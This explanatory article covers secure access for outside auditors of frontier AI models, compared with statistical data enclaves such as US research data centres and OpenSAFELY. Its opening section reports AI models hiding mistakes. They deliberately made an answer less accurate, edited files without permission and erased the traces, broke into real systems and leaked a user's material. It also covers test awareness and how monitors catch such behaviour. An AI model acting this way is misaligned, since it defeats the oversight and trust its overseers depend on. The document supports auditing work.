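# How outside auditors can inspect frontier AI models without leaking them

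## What auditors need to see and how it can leak

In an AI audit, people from outside a company examine its models, records or practices. The auditors may be nonprofit research groups, commercial firms or government bodies. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and a developer is a company that trains and owns such a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes thorough auditing as outside checking of developers' safety and security claims "based on deep, secure access to non-public information".

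Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate reasons to keep a good deal confidential, so somebody has to examine the secrets and report on them without revealing them. But every outsider who sees them gives rival companies, criminals and foreign intelligence services another possible way to obtain them. Security specialists call the unauthorised removal of protected information exfiltration, whether somebody copies a file, rebuilds it from fragments or remembers what was in it. Statistical agencies, bank supervisors and drug regulators have dealt with versions of this problem for decades, in quite different ways.

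### One audit question and the records behind it

An auditor may want to know whether a model hid its mistakes while the developer's own staff were using it. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a long technical account of the model's testing, reported this behaviour in earlier versions of the model. One version came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a method its instructions prohibited. It then worked the problem again by itself and wrote in its reasoning text that the final answer should not be too accurate. In another case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit and kept the changes out of the project's version history.

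Such episodes were rare, occurring in fewer than 0.001% of interactions in internal testing, according to Anthropic. Its automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. If one transcript in a million contains a cover-up, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing any, and an auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one needs about three million transcripts. The auditor therefore needs either nearly the whole log, or the developer's monitoring tool and enough evidence to judge what it misses. Testing before release is a poor substitute because it can miss serious problems. Anthropic tested the model for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent, but the worst behaviour was discovered only in monitored use.

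Even the right transcript may not give an auditor enough evidence of what a model intended. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts a case in which the model injected code into a file to give itself a permission, removed the traces, and described the removal as innocent tidying. Anthropic's researchers then examined the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word, using a tool that translates them into English. The tool's label for the same step was "cleanup to avoid detection". An auditor with only the transcript could have suspected concealment but would have had little evidence for it.

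In July, Anthropic said that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because they believed they were in a simulation, as their reasoning text stated. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. It based its revised view on a closer reading of the reasoning text, on activations, and on resampling, in which researchers restart the model from a chosen point in a transcript, change the evidence in front of it, and see whether its actions change. When they made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that the internet was real, it mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Resampling requires access to the same version of the model that was running at the time.

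Auditors therefore need many things to answer one fairly simple question: logs of internal use, the old model version, its activations on the suspicious transcripts, the monitoring tool with its error rates, and someone who can explain which traffic the monitoring never covered.

### Four groups of artifacts

Everything on that list except the person is an artifact, meaning a file or record that an auditor may need to examine.

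Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a large model may have a trillion of them. Anyone who steals a copy and has enough hardware can run the model outside the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

Weights-adjacent artifacts are things computed from the weights or closely related to them. They include activations, gradients (the direction in which training would change each weight), full output probabilities (the model's score for every possible next word, where a customer sees only the chosen word), intermediate checkpoints (snapshots of the weights taken partway through training) and training settings. These artifacts vary widely. A late checkpoint is a working model and about as bad to lose as the finished one, while the training settings might be forty lines of text.

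Logs record what people asked a model and what it answered, along with its reasoning text and the actions it took. Logs of internal use are full of the developer's source code and plans. Logs of public use hold users' private conversations, and those users have no say when a developer and an auditor negotiate access. There are so many logs that it is easy to hand over the wrong ones. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which the model also had live internet access. Staff found that set, which contained a fourth break-in, only while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity.

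Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The material includes the questions, answer keys, scoring code and results, and some of it is hazardous in itself. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that full transcripts of internal tests might contain details about specific pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Auditors also own evaluations and have their own reasons for keeping them secret.

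### Levels of access

As far as the public knew, outside audits of proprietary models in early 2024 were almost entirely black-box, meaning that auditors could query the model and see its answers but not its internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is inadequate. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They also cannot separate the model's behaviour from the effects of the filters around it, so they cannot tell which of the two produced a refusal. Black-box access works well for proving that a behaviour exists, since one clear example is enough, but it is much less useful for showing that a behaviour is absent.

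White-box access lets the auditor inspect a model's internals or run computations on them. The auditor can use gradients to guide attacks, read activations, and fine-tune the model, which means briefly training it further in a way that can bring out abilities it does not normally display. Casper and colleagues distinguished full white-box access, which lets the auditor copy the weights, from "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any computation through an interface but not copy the weights. In their tally of audit techniques, the restricted version permitted everything the full version did except copying, so an auditor loses very little by leaving the weights where they are. However, the auditor has to trust that the interface is running the real model.

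Documents and staff make up a further kind of access, which Casper and colleagues named "outside-the-box". Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divided such material by sensitivity:

- Organisation charts, policies and board papers carry little security risk, and establish only what the company intends to do.
- Written procedures and system documentation carry moderate risk, since a description of a safeguard may help someone get around it, and they let an auditor judge whether the design is sound.
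- Interviews and incident records are more sensitive again, and without them an auditor cannot tell whether a control works in practice.
- Logs, weights and evaluation files carry the highest risk, and an auditor who goes without them can give no assurance about the model itself.

Auditors can learn a lot from documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the unredacted text of its own report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, a draft internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The answers led METR to drop or downgrade some objections. But METR also learned that a scan of training environments had failed to run on 4% of them, and that one experiment had methodological problems, which made it think uncaught errors elsewhere were more likely. This kind of access lets an auditor check whether the developer's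 argument is coherent, but an auditor working from written answers largely has to trust the developer that the records behind the argument are complete.

In 2026, researchers turned these distinctions into grades. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access: black-box queries with minimal information, partial access to internals with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. Brundage and colleagues instead grade the confidence an audit can support. They place the best current practice at the lowest of four levels and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

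In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access to a model's internals helps by training small detectors to separate lies from honest replies in four openly available language models. They scored the detectors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's hidden layers (its intermediate stages of computation), the average score was 0.90. Adding one layer raised it to 0.98. With one layer and only 100 transcripts, it was 0.92. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. This should encourage a developer who worries about leaks, since one layer exposes less than all of them.

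However, Goyal and colleagues had trained the detectors on models told to deceive. On other types of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one type it was close to chance. A coding agent that hides its own mistake without being told to looks more like these other types, so an auditor should treat activation readings as one piece of evidence among several. The value of seeing a model's internals also depends on the question. When the same researchers had detectors estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, more queries helped far more than deeper access did.

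In practice, auditors get a mix of these levels of access. To assess how far Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, METR (2026) could query the model for ten business days with its reasoning visible. It also had scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. That access would not answer the question about cover-ups, which requires internal logs. Three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after the company's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions but, according to Goyal and colleagues, could not query the main model involved.

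### How the developer's secrets get out

The crudest way to leak weights, checkpoints or log archives is to copy them in bulk. An auditor with download rights can take the files, or code that the auditor runs on the developer's machines can copy them elsewhere. The standard defence is to keep the files on the developer's servers and have the auditor use them through an interface or on site.

An auditor without access to a model's files may still be able to reconstruct part of the model by collecting enough of its outputs, because these depend in regular ways on its internal structure. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and some of its architecture, and that activations and gradients make it easier to recover some of its parameters. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can also use ordinary query access to extract training data or to distil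 a model, which means training a cheaper one on its answers. A developer already runs that risk with every paying customer, so an auditor's queries to a released model add almost nothing to it. The added risk is greater when the model is unreleased, or when the auditor receives a version without safeguards, as auditors often should.

Auditors can also leak what they remember. An auditor who spends a month among a developer's researchers will learn which training methods worked and, perhaps more usefully, which expensive ones failed. Auditors tend to serve several developers, and Charnock and colleagues worry that they could unintentionally carry this knowledge from one to the next. Searching auditors as they leave would not detect it, so the available defences are legal and social: confidentiality agreements, telling each auditor only what the task requires, and the waiting periods that Brundage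 and colleagues recommend for people who move between auditing and industry.

A published report can leak secrets even when everyone involved has approved it, because the evidence that makes a finding persuasive is often secret. Developers therefore usually ask for a redaction right, the power to remove passages. METR's review of the sabotage report examined five redactions that Anthropic had made in its own text, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought all five were reasonable on balance, though it believed Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted material had not much influenced METR's conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.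 Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and giving the complete one to the board, and in some cases to regulators, but the public would still have to rely on the auditor's word.

Finally, information can be stolen from the auditor. An audit firm's laptops may hold notes, transcripts, passwords to the developer's systems, and methods that work for getting around a model's safeguards. The firm will often be much smaller than the developer and spend much less on security. A firm with five developers as clients is an especially attractive target, because one break-in could expose information about all of them. Charnock and colleagues list defences used in other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, access limited to the minimum necessary, and records of who opened which file.

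Such measures work only if they are set up correctly. All four break-ins that Anthropic investigated took place in test environments from the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the internet connected. No secrets were stolen from an auditor in these cases, but they show how an ordinary error between two organisations can defeat a precaution that both believed was in place. Auditors who use AI tools to read logs face another risk, because the tools themselves could leak material. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview once posted an internal user's technical material to a public web page against that user's wishes.

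### The reverse leak

The auditor's secrets can also leak to the developer. When an auditor sends a private test question to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can read it. Casper and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Even a developer with no intention of cheating may train later models on usage logs that include the auditor's questions, and the next model will then do well on them because it has already seen them.

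In the cover-up example, the auditor might set up a situation in which the model could hide an error, and see what it does. This works only while the situation looks real to the model. Models already notice tests fairly often. When Anthropic analysed Claude Mythos Preview's internals, it found signs that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. A model trained on the auditor's scenarios would presumably notice more often.

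Deeper access tends to worsen the reverse leak, from auditor to developer, because white-box tests usually have to run on the developer's machines, where the developer can see the auditor's methods and code as well as its questions. A contract can forbid the developer to look, and hardware enclaves, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read, could in principle prevent it. An auditor with neither protection has to treat each private question as known to the developer after one use, and keep writing new ones.

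### What an export limit protects

One obvious safeguard is to cap how much data can leave the developer's systems each day. For weights the calculation is simple:

days needed to copy = (number of weights × bytes per weight) ÷ bytes allowed out per day

A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 terabyte. Under a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, copying them would take about 1,000 days. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so the stolen model would be about nine releases out of date by the time a thief finished copying it. The developer would also have nearly three years to notice someone using the full allowance every day.

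Compressing the weights to half a byte each would cut the time needed to steal them from 1,000 days to 500. If the limit applies per account, a thief who controls ten accounts could cut the time from 1,000 days to 100, so the limit has to cover everything that leaves by any route. Even so, a developer could make the limit much tighter before it interfered with exporting charts and summary tables.

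The same limit affects other artifacts very differently. The illustrative sizes below assume a model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte activations per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), chat transcripts of about 60 kilobytes, and test questions of about 1 kilobyte.

| Artifact | Approximate size | Time to export at 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-weight model | 1 terabyte | 1,000 days |
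| Raw activations for one 10,000-token session | 20 gigabytes | 20 days |
| 10,000 private conversations | 600 megabytes | 14 hours |
| A private test of 500 questions | 500 kilobytes | 43 seconds |
| One page describing a training method | 3 kilobytes | a quarter of a second |

Limits on how much data an auditor can send out protect model weights, but not training methods. A valuable method can fit on one page. To block that page, a developer would have to set the limit below 3 kilobytes a day, which would also stop the auditor from sending out its findings, and the auditor could still memorise the page. Volume limits also do little to protect users' conversations or test questions, and not much to prevent distillation, because a gigabyte of text can contain a great many of the model's answers.

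### What "low risk" should mean

No arrangement eliminates the risk of leaks, because an audit must disclose something to be of much use, and any finding gives competitors some information. For example, if an auditor reports only that it searched three million internal transcripts and found no cover-ups, competitors learn that the developer has at least that many transcripts and a workable way to search them.

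Developers also do not demand zero risk of leaks elsewhere. Their employees know the methods, and some can access the weights. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. It makes more sense to consider the risk an audit adds, which for each artifact and channel is the increase in the likelihood of a loss multiplied by how bad that loss would be. Charnock and colleagues think leaks by auditors are unlikely. That is a judgement rather than a measured rate, but the industry is young and has had few deep audits, so much better evidence is not yet available.

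"Low" has to mean something different for each artifact. For weights, it can be a strict engineering requirement that neither an auditor nor a thief with an auditor's password can remove a usable copy before the developer is likely to notice. For users' conversations, it should mean that the auditor can take away counts and conclusions but not the text. For an auditor's private tests, it means that the developer can't train on them until the auditor has finished relying on the results. Methods can't be protected as firmly, but the developer can limit how many people know a method, give them strong reasons to stay quiet, and show them only what the audit question requires. For example, an auditor looking for cover-ups needs the logs and the old model version, but can probably do without the recipe for the next one.

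## Statistical data enclaves: bringing the researcher or the code to the data

Statistical agencies hold records that pose much the same problem as an AI developer's logs. The records describe people who never agreed to let outsiders read them, and many questions can't be answered without the full detail. An agency that hands out copies loses control of them. Agencies have therefore built data enclaves, which are controlled places or computer systems where approved people analyse confidential data that never leaves. In the main American version, researchers usually work on the records in a secure room. OpenSAFELY, an English system for health records, runs researchers' code on the records without giving the researchers direct access to them.

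### One economist's route to the records

The United States has 37 Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* page, last revised in February 2026. There were 20 when the bureau opened one in Wisconsin (Census Bureau, 2015). Most are on university campuses or inside Federal Reserve Banks. They provide microdata, meaning records of individual people, households and businesses.

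Suppose an economist wants to know whether factories raise wages after they start exporting. Published tables give totals for industries and states, but she needs to follow the same factories from year to year, so she applies for the microdata.

She submits a proposal through a website that 16 federal statistical agencies share. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* page sets out what happens next. At least two subject experts read the proposal, and other staff check it for policy problems, disclosure risk and whether the data exist. She has to show that public data would not do, that she can finish the work in the time proposed, and that her purpose is statistical, which means describing groups. Nobody may use the records to make a decision about a particular person or firm. (An AI auditor's whole job is to reach a judgement about a particular firm, so this condition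 at least would have to go.)

She must also show that her project benefits the Census Bureau under one of thirteen headings, for example by documenting errors in the export records. This requirement follows from Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the census. It lets only sworn staff examine individual records, and lets the Bureau swear in outsiders only to assist with its own work. Legally, the economist is a temporary helper. FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), the programme's manual, states that no individual has a "right" to appointment.

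The Bureau allows itself twelve weeks to decide on a proposal. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, which runs the shared website, reports agencies' actual times in its *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026). Across the federal statistical system, a proposal to a single agency took 53 days on average in 2025, and one involving several agencies took 129. Since the website opened in December 2022, proposals that also needed approval from a body outside the system, such as a state government, have averaged 196 days.

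Once the economist has approval, she can submit her background papers. She gives fingerprints, lists her past homes, jobs and foreign travel, and sits for an interview. The Census Bureau tells applicants to allow at least three to four months. She must have lived in the United States for three of the past five years. The Bureau suspends her access if she later works abroad for three months or more.

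She then takes an oath to protect confidential information for life and receives what the Bureau calls special sworn status. If she discloses such information, she faces the same penalties as a Census Bureau employee: up to five years in prison, a fine, or both. Title 13 limits the fine to $5,000, but a general law on federal fines may raise the limit to $250,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025).

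### Inside the room

The economist works at a thin client, a terminal with no hard drive. It shows her a desktop that runs on Census Bureau servers elsewhere, so someone who stole the machines in the room would get none of the confidential data files. The network has no connection to the internet or to email, and laptops and memory sticks have to stay outside. Bureau staff must upload any dataset of her own that she wants to add. She can exchange messages with project colleagues at other centres inside the project's workspace.

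Within that workspace she can open the files, sort them, look at data on single factories and run as many models as she likes, provided she sticks to the approved project. She cannot take home handwritten notes. Nothing leaves until the Bureau's staff have reviewed it, which typically takes about six weeks. Until they clear a result, she cannot tell a co-author whether the effect on wages was positive or negative.

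The room is less secure than this makes it sound. The FSRDC rules let the researcher keep a phone with her and play downloaded music, but not make calls or go online. The Census Bureau web page is stricter and describes phone use as prohibited. The equipment prevents bulk copying, but she could still photograph the screen or remember what she saw, so the enclave relies on her oath to cover those risks.

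Changing topics is also difficult. If she proposed to study wages and now wants to study factory closures instead, she needs an expansion of scope or a new proposal. Expansions are rare, and a project can have no more than two. When she finishes, she must give the Bureau a working paper, a technical report detailed enough for others to reproduce the benefits she promised, and a certificate describing those benefits. The Bureau will not release her final results until it has the certificate.

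The Census Bureau does not charge researchers directly, but the institutions that host the centres charge fees to recover their costs. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Data Access Fees* page, centres customarily charge $15,000 to $20,000 per project per year. Researchers from outside the Pennsylvania centre's consortium can expect to pay that much, while the university's own researchers currently pay nothing.

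Some agencies add their own fees. The National Center for Health Statistics charges at least $3,000 per project and may charge another $1,800 to process sworn status, according to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* page. The Bureau of Economic Analysis planned to charge $7,744 for the first year of a project in fiscal 2027. Matching a researcher's own file of named people to the government's records costs at least $25,000 per dataset.

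### The Five Safes

Data services in several countries explain rules like these with a framework called the Five Safes. Felix Ritchie devised it around 2003 at the Office for National Statistics, the UK's statistical agency, to describe how the agency's own secure data laboratory worked. It breaks the decision to grant access into five questions:

- Safe projects: is this a proper use of the data? The economist's proposal and her promised benefit to the Bureau belong here.
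- Safe people: will the researcher follow the rules? The background check, yearly training and oath are meant to settle this.
- Safe settings: does the room or system prevent unauthorised use? This covers the terminals, the locked door and the missing internet connection.
- Safe data: how much could somebody learn about an individual from the data itself? Deleting names helps less than one might hope, since anyone in the trade can recognise a county's only steel mill.
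- Safe outputs: could the released results give somebody away?

Each of the five can be more or less "safe", and the agency is supposed to judge them together. When it puts a file on a public website, it can't control who downloads it, why or where, so it has to make the data very safe by removing detail. Removing detail protects people but makes the file useless for many questions. In a data enclave, the agency keeps the detail and compensates by controlling the people, the setting and the outputs more strictly.

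The American centres make the same trade-off on a smaller scale in their remote access policy. A home office is less secure than a locked laboratory, so the Census Bureau allows remote work only on some projects, excludes those that involve federal tax information, and makes all new researchers start in the laboratory. It relies on less sensitive data and the researcher's track record to make up for the weaker physical security. Some agencies do not think this is enough and have refused to take part.

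One control can make up for a weakness in another only if both block the same leak. Suppose one researcher in 1,000 would try to copy a file, and the terminals block 99 attempts in 100. If the two are independent, the chance that a given researcher succeeds in copying a file is 1 in 100,000. But the terminals can't stop a researcher from memorising a firm's sales figures and telling a competitor. If one researcher in 1,000 would do that, the risk stays at 1 in 1,000 however good the terminals are. To reduce it, the agency would have to choose researchers more carefully or stop showing them the figures.

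The framework also has no rule for how much extra vetting makes up for a less secure room, so a service that wants to widen access, or to refuse everybody, can describe either policy as balanced. It is most useful as a checklist that makes it harder to forget one of the five.

### OpenSAFELY: the code goes in and the researcher stays out

In 2020, a group led by Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford built OpenSAFELY with several partners, on behalf of NHS England, which runs the country's health service. Doctors urgently needed to know who was most likely to die of Covid-19. They could find out from family doctors' records, which cover nearly everyone in England but also include things that people have told nobody else. Copying the records to a new database would have created another place to steal them from, so the group left them in the data centres of the companies that already supplied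 the doctors' software, and ran the analysis there. Its first large study, published in *Nature* in 2020, covered 17 million adults.

An analyst with an approved project works in this order:

1. She writes code that defines the patients and facts she needs, such as all adults with diabetes on a certain date and their latest blood pressure.
2. The software produces dummy data, a table of invented patients with the same columns. She develops the whole analysis against it on her own computer.
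3. She puts the code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, and asks for a run. The system sends the code to the data centre, where it runs on the real records.
4. The results, which should be totals, charts and model estimates, go to a secure area. She can look at them there and ask for their release, and trained checkers decide what may leave.
5. A public website lists the run, including who asked for it and which project it belonged to.

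She never opens a patient's record, so she cannot look up a neighbour, photograph a screen of diagnoses or remember what was wrong with a politician. In terms of the Five Safes, the setting prevents disclosures that the American centres rely on the oath to prevent, including disclosures from memory, which better terminals could not stop.

A dishonest analyst could still write code that hides one patient's details in an innocent-looking table. The checkers might catch it. If they did not, the code and the log would remain as evidence against her. That is a deterrent for somebody with a career to lose, but it would not undo the leak of the patient's details.

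Public logging also lets anyone look for signs that a project approved for one purpose has drifted into another. Much less is public at the American centres, where the Census Bureau publishes each project's title, abstract, location, dates, researchers and datasets, but not the record of what the researchers did at their terminals. A public log does have a drawback for anyone whose methods depend on surprise. If an AI auditor published each private test as it ran, the developer would see the questions.

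### What the analyst gives up

The biggest loss under OpenSAFELY is the ability to browse the real records. For example, the economist in the American laboratory might notice that wages at 300 factories dropped to zero in the same year. She could open a few of the records, see that all the factories had changed owner, and work out that each had kept operating under a new identification number. An afternoon of checking would keep her from reporting a collapse in wages that never happened.

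She would probably never have seen the problem in dummy data, because invented records contain only the oddities that somebody thought to include. To find it, she would have had to suspect that something was wrong, write code to count zeros by year, request a run, study the table, guess at a cause and write more code to test the guess. Code that runs on the real records but gives a wrong answer is more worrying than code that crashes, because a crash at least shows that there is an error.

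Someone looking for a kind of behaviour that nobody has described yet loses a great deal this way, while an analyst who knows exactly what to count loses little and gains the convenience of working from her own desk.

| | US research data centres | OpenSAFELY |
|---|---|---|
| Reading individual records | Yes, within the approved project | No |
| Finding an unexpected error | Look at the odd records | Suspect it, then write code to count it |
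| Carrying details away in memory | Possible, with criminal penalties | Limited to the summary results |
| Place of work | A secure laboratory, with some remote access | The analyst's own desk |
| What the public can see | A description of each project | Each project and every run |

Both approaches protect well against bulk theft by ordinary users, who never hold the files. The American one lets researchers explore the data freely, which requires trusting them, so vetting takes months. OpenSAFELY requires less trust, but because its analysts work without seeing the data, the data must be tidy and well documented.

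### What happens after a breach

Under Census Bureau rules, accessing, inspecting or releasing confidential information without authorisation is a breach. The economist commits one if she tells a friend that a particular company is in the data, even if she says nothing else about it. Casual browsing is also illegal. She has one hour to report a suspected breach that involves personal information, and one business day for other confidential records.

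The handbook's penalties depend on whether the researcher released something harmless without permission or disclosed something the law protects. If she emails a colleague an average that the Bureau would have cleared if she had asked, the Bureau suspends her access for a first offence and sends a warning letter, normally copied to her head of department. For a second, it bans her from applying for new projects for a year and writes to the head of her university. For a third, it revokes her sworn status and bans her for life. If she discloses protected information, the Bureau suspends her status immediately, and may ban her for life and refer the case for prosecution.

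Two details of this scheme seem well designed. If a researcher's first offence was an accident, and especially if she reported it herself, the Bureau can choose not to involve her boss, which gives people a reason to report their mistakes. The Bureau may also close a centre, temporarily or permanently, after two breaches there within twelve months, so her colleagues have a strong interest in whether she follows security rules such as locking her screen.

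It is much harder to tell how often researchers are punished. The handbook lists penalties but no cases or totals, and the public list of projects doesn't record suspensions. Outsiders can see that the sanctions are severe, but they can't work out the breach rate or how much the sanctions contribute to the centres' safety. Even a published count of zero would be weak evidence that researchers weren't revealing secrets from memory, since a researcher who passes on a figure in conversation leaves nothing for the Bureau to find.

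### Delay and unequal access

If the economist's proposal takes the average 53 days and her background check takes three to four months, she will first log in about five or six months after applying, not counting the time she spent writing the proposal. She will then wait about six weeks each time she wants results released. These delays are tolerable for a study of factory wages over twenty years, but an AI auditor who waited that long could find that a newer model had already replaced the one under audit.

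The average also does not show the worst cases. In 2025, four federal agencies paused reviews, postponed their application windows or withdrew datasets, mostly because they lacked staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended access to all but six of its restricted datasets and cancelled most projects using the suspended ones, including projects already under way. The tax service's statistics division had approved projects in 2024 but then could not bring the researchers on board because of a hiring freeze. NCSES acknowledges that the pauses pushed some reviews past their deadlines, and applications still waiting presumably do not count towards the average. Researchers who had followed every rule still lost access, because agencies grant it at their own discretion and can stop doing so.

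Critics complain even more about who gets access. In *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026) examined 91,570 economics articles by US-based researchers from 1991 to 2019 and found 589 that used confidential Census Bureau data. Of those, 59% had an author who had already published in one of the five leading journals, compared with 38% of the other articles. Similarly, 42% had an author from a top-ten department, compared with 35% of the others.

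They conclude from this that use is "predominantly limited to established researchers from prestigious institutions", which is rather stronger than their numbers support. More than half of the articles had no author from a top-ten department, and about two in five had no author with an earlier paper in a leading journal. Use does tilt towards well-established researchers, but the tilt is much clearer in individual reputation than in department.

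Researchers who cannot get in seem to miss something valuable. Papers that used the data were 50% more likely to appear in a leading journal than other papers by the same author. Some of this difference could exist because researchers save their best ideas for data that are hard to get, but Nagaraj and colleagues use the gradual opening of new centres to argue that such selection does not explain the result. One administrator told them that a one-hour commute is enough to stop a researcher from applying.

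The centres' geography makes this worse. They cluster on the coasts and at elite universities, which Amy O'Hara, who directs Georgetown University's centre, called "ridiculous", as quoted in Mathematica's *Expanding Data Access for Researchers*. The rules for opening a centre help explain the pattern, because a host must show that it already has researchers who want the data and must find money to build and run the laboratory. Universities that meet those conditions tend to be rich already. Of the 125 institutions in the centres' consortia, 78 were universities in the highest category of research activity, according to Castro (2024), *Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*.

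*The Gift of Federal Statistics*, by Sarathy and boyd, offers a less comfortable explanation for the favouritism. Sarathy and boyd interviewed 15 officials, centre staff, researchers and funders, and found that the centres manage risk partly through bureaucracy and trusted networks, because they have little money and work in a highly political system. An agency cannot see an applicant's intentions, so it relies on people and institutions it already knows. On this account, some of the favouritism comes from applying the "safe people" test, and an agency that wanted to end the favouritism would need another way to decide whom to trust.

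The programme accepts much of the criticism. Castro, who advises the programme but was giving his own views, described access as "dominated by high-resource institutions" and presented early results from a government-commissioned study of the barriers. Academics surveyed for the study rated online access 4.9 out of 5 for usefulness and in-person access 3.3. Only 29% of respondents at minority-serving institutions said they could easily find information about the centres, compared with 55% at predominantly white ones, although the second group had just 38 people.

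Besides the study, the agencies can cite the growing number of centres, the shared application website and remote access for some projects. These should help a sociologist who wants household survey data and lives four hours from the nearest laboratory, at least after her first stint there. They help the economist studying factories less, because business records often contain federal tax information, which the Census Bureau does not let remote users access. She will probably still have to make the drive.

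## How enclaves check what leaves

An economist who has analyzed factory wages in a data enclave wants to take home a table, a regression and a few charts. Staff must first decide whether anyone could use them to work out the figures for one factory or one worker. Statisticians call this review output checking. The training slides *SDC Output checking* list two possible errors, which are releasing an unsafe result and withholding a safe one.

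### The checker's rules

The checker starts by counting how many factories each number in the table is based on. If a cell gives average sales of $50 million for two steel mills, either owner can double the average and subtract its own sales to learn what its rival sold. Data enclaves therefore set a minimum count for each cell, say five. If a cell has too few factories, the economist can merge it with a neighbouring county or leave it blank. If she leaves it blank and the table also shows the total for the row, she has to blank a second cell in that row, because readers could otherwise work out the missing figure by subtraction.

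Some data enclaves never go below the minimum. In others, as *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (Ritchie, 2022) explains, it is a default that guides discussion between the checker and the researcher. According to the guide *Quantitative Data*, all the major British data enclaves in social science and public health outside Northern Ireland take this flexible approach. A researcher there can ask for an exception if the result is important and she can show it is safe, but the checker has the final say. The flexible approach takes skilled staff and a good deal of their time.

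A cell can pass the minimum-count check and still expose a firm. Suppose twelve factories have total sales of $100 million. The largest sold $91 million, the second-largest $6 million and the other ten $3 million between them. The owner of the second-largest can subtract its own $6 million and conclude that the largest sold at most $94 million, which is about 3% too high. Checkers catch such cells with dominance rules. Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* lists two common ones. Under the (n, k) rule, a cell fails if its n largest contributors supply more than k per cent of the total. Under the p% rule, it fails if one contributor could estimate another's figure to within p per cent. The factory cell would fail the first rule with n = 1 and k = 75, and the second with p = 10. *Producing Safe Tables* notes that dominance rules are useless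 for tables that only count people, since each person adds exactly one.

Regression results are usually safer than tables because each coefficient blends information from the whole sample, but the checker looks for exceptions. If the economist adds a variable that equals one for a single factory that had a fire and zero for all the others, the regression fits that factory perfectly. Anyone who has the coefficients and knows the factory's other characteristics can then calculate its exact average wage. A regression with a separate term for every combination of county and industry is equivalent to a table of averages, so the checker should apply the minimum count to it. Plots of residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted values, show one dot per factory and usually can't leave the enclave.

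Some data enclaves have a second person check every output. If each checker misses one unsafe result in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. Adding a second checker also means that more safe results are rejected. If each wrongly rejects 5% of safe results and either can block a release, together they reject nearly 10%. Their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because both learned the same rules.

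### Two harmless averages

Those rules apply to one result at a time, and two safe results can be unsafe together. Suppose a researcher publishes the average salary of ten people, $52,000. Another publishes the average for nine of the same ten, $50,000. Both pass a minimum count of five. Anyone who knows which person is missing from the second group can find that person's salary:

(10 × $52,000) − (9 × $50,000) = $520,000 − $450,000 = $70,000

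Statisticians call this differencing. A minimum count of ten would block this pair, but the subtraction also works on averages over 1,000 people and over 999 of them. If the agency rounds those averages to the nearest dollar, the answer is still accurate to within about $1,000. Rounding to the nearest $100 would raise the error to as much as $100,000, enough to protect most people.

Noticing the pair is harder, because the two researchers may have asked months apart. A checker with 1,000 earlier results on file has about 500,000 pairs to consider, and an attacker can also combine anywhere from three results to thousands.

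### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

The Census Bureau tested how far an outsider could take this using the published tables from its 2010 census. It had protected the tables by swapping some households between areas and combining people into totals. But it had published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps, some of which have only one resident.

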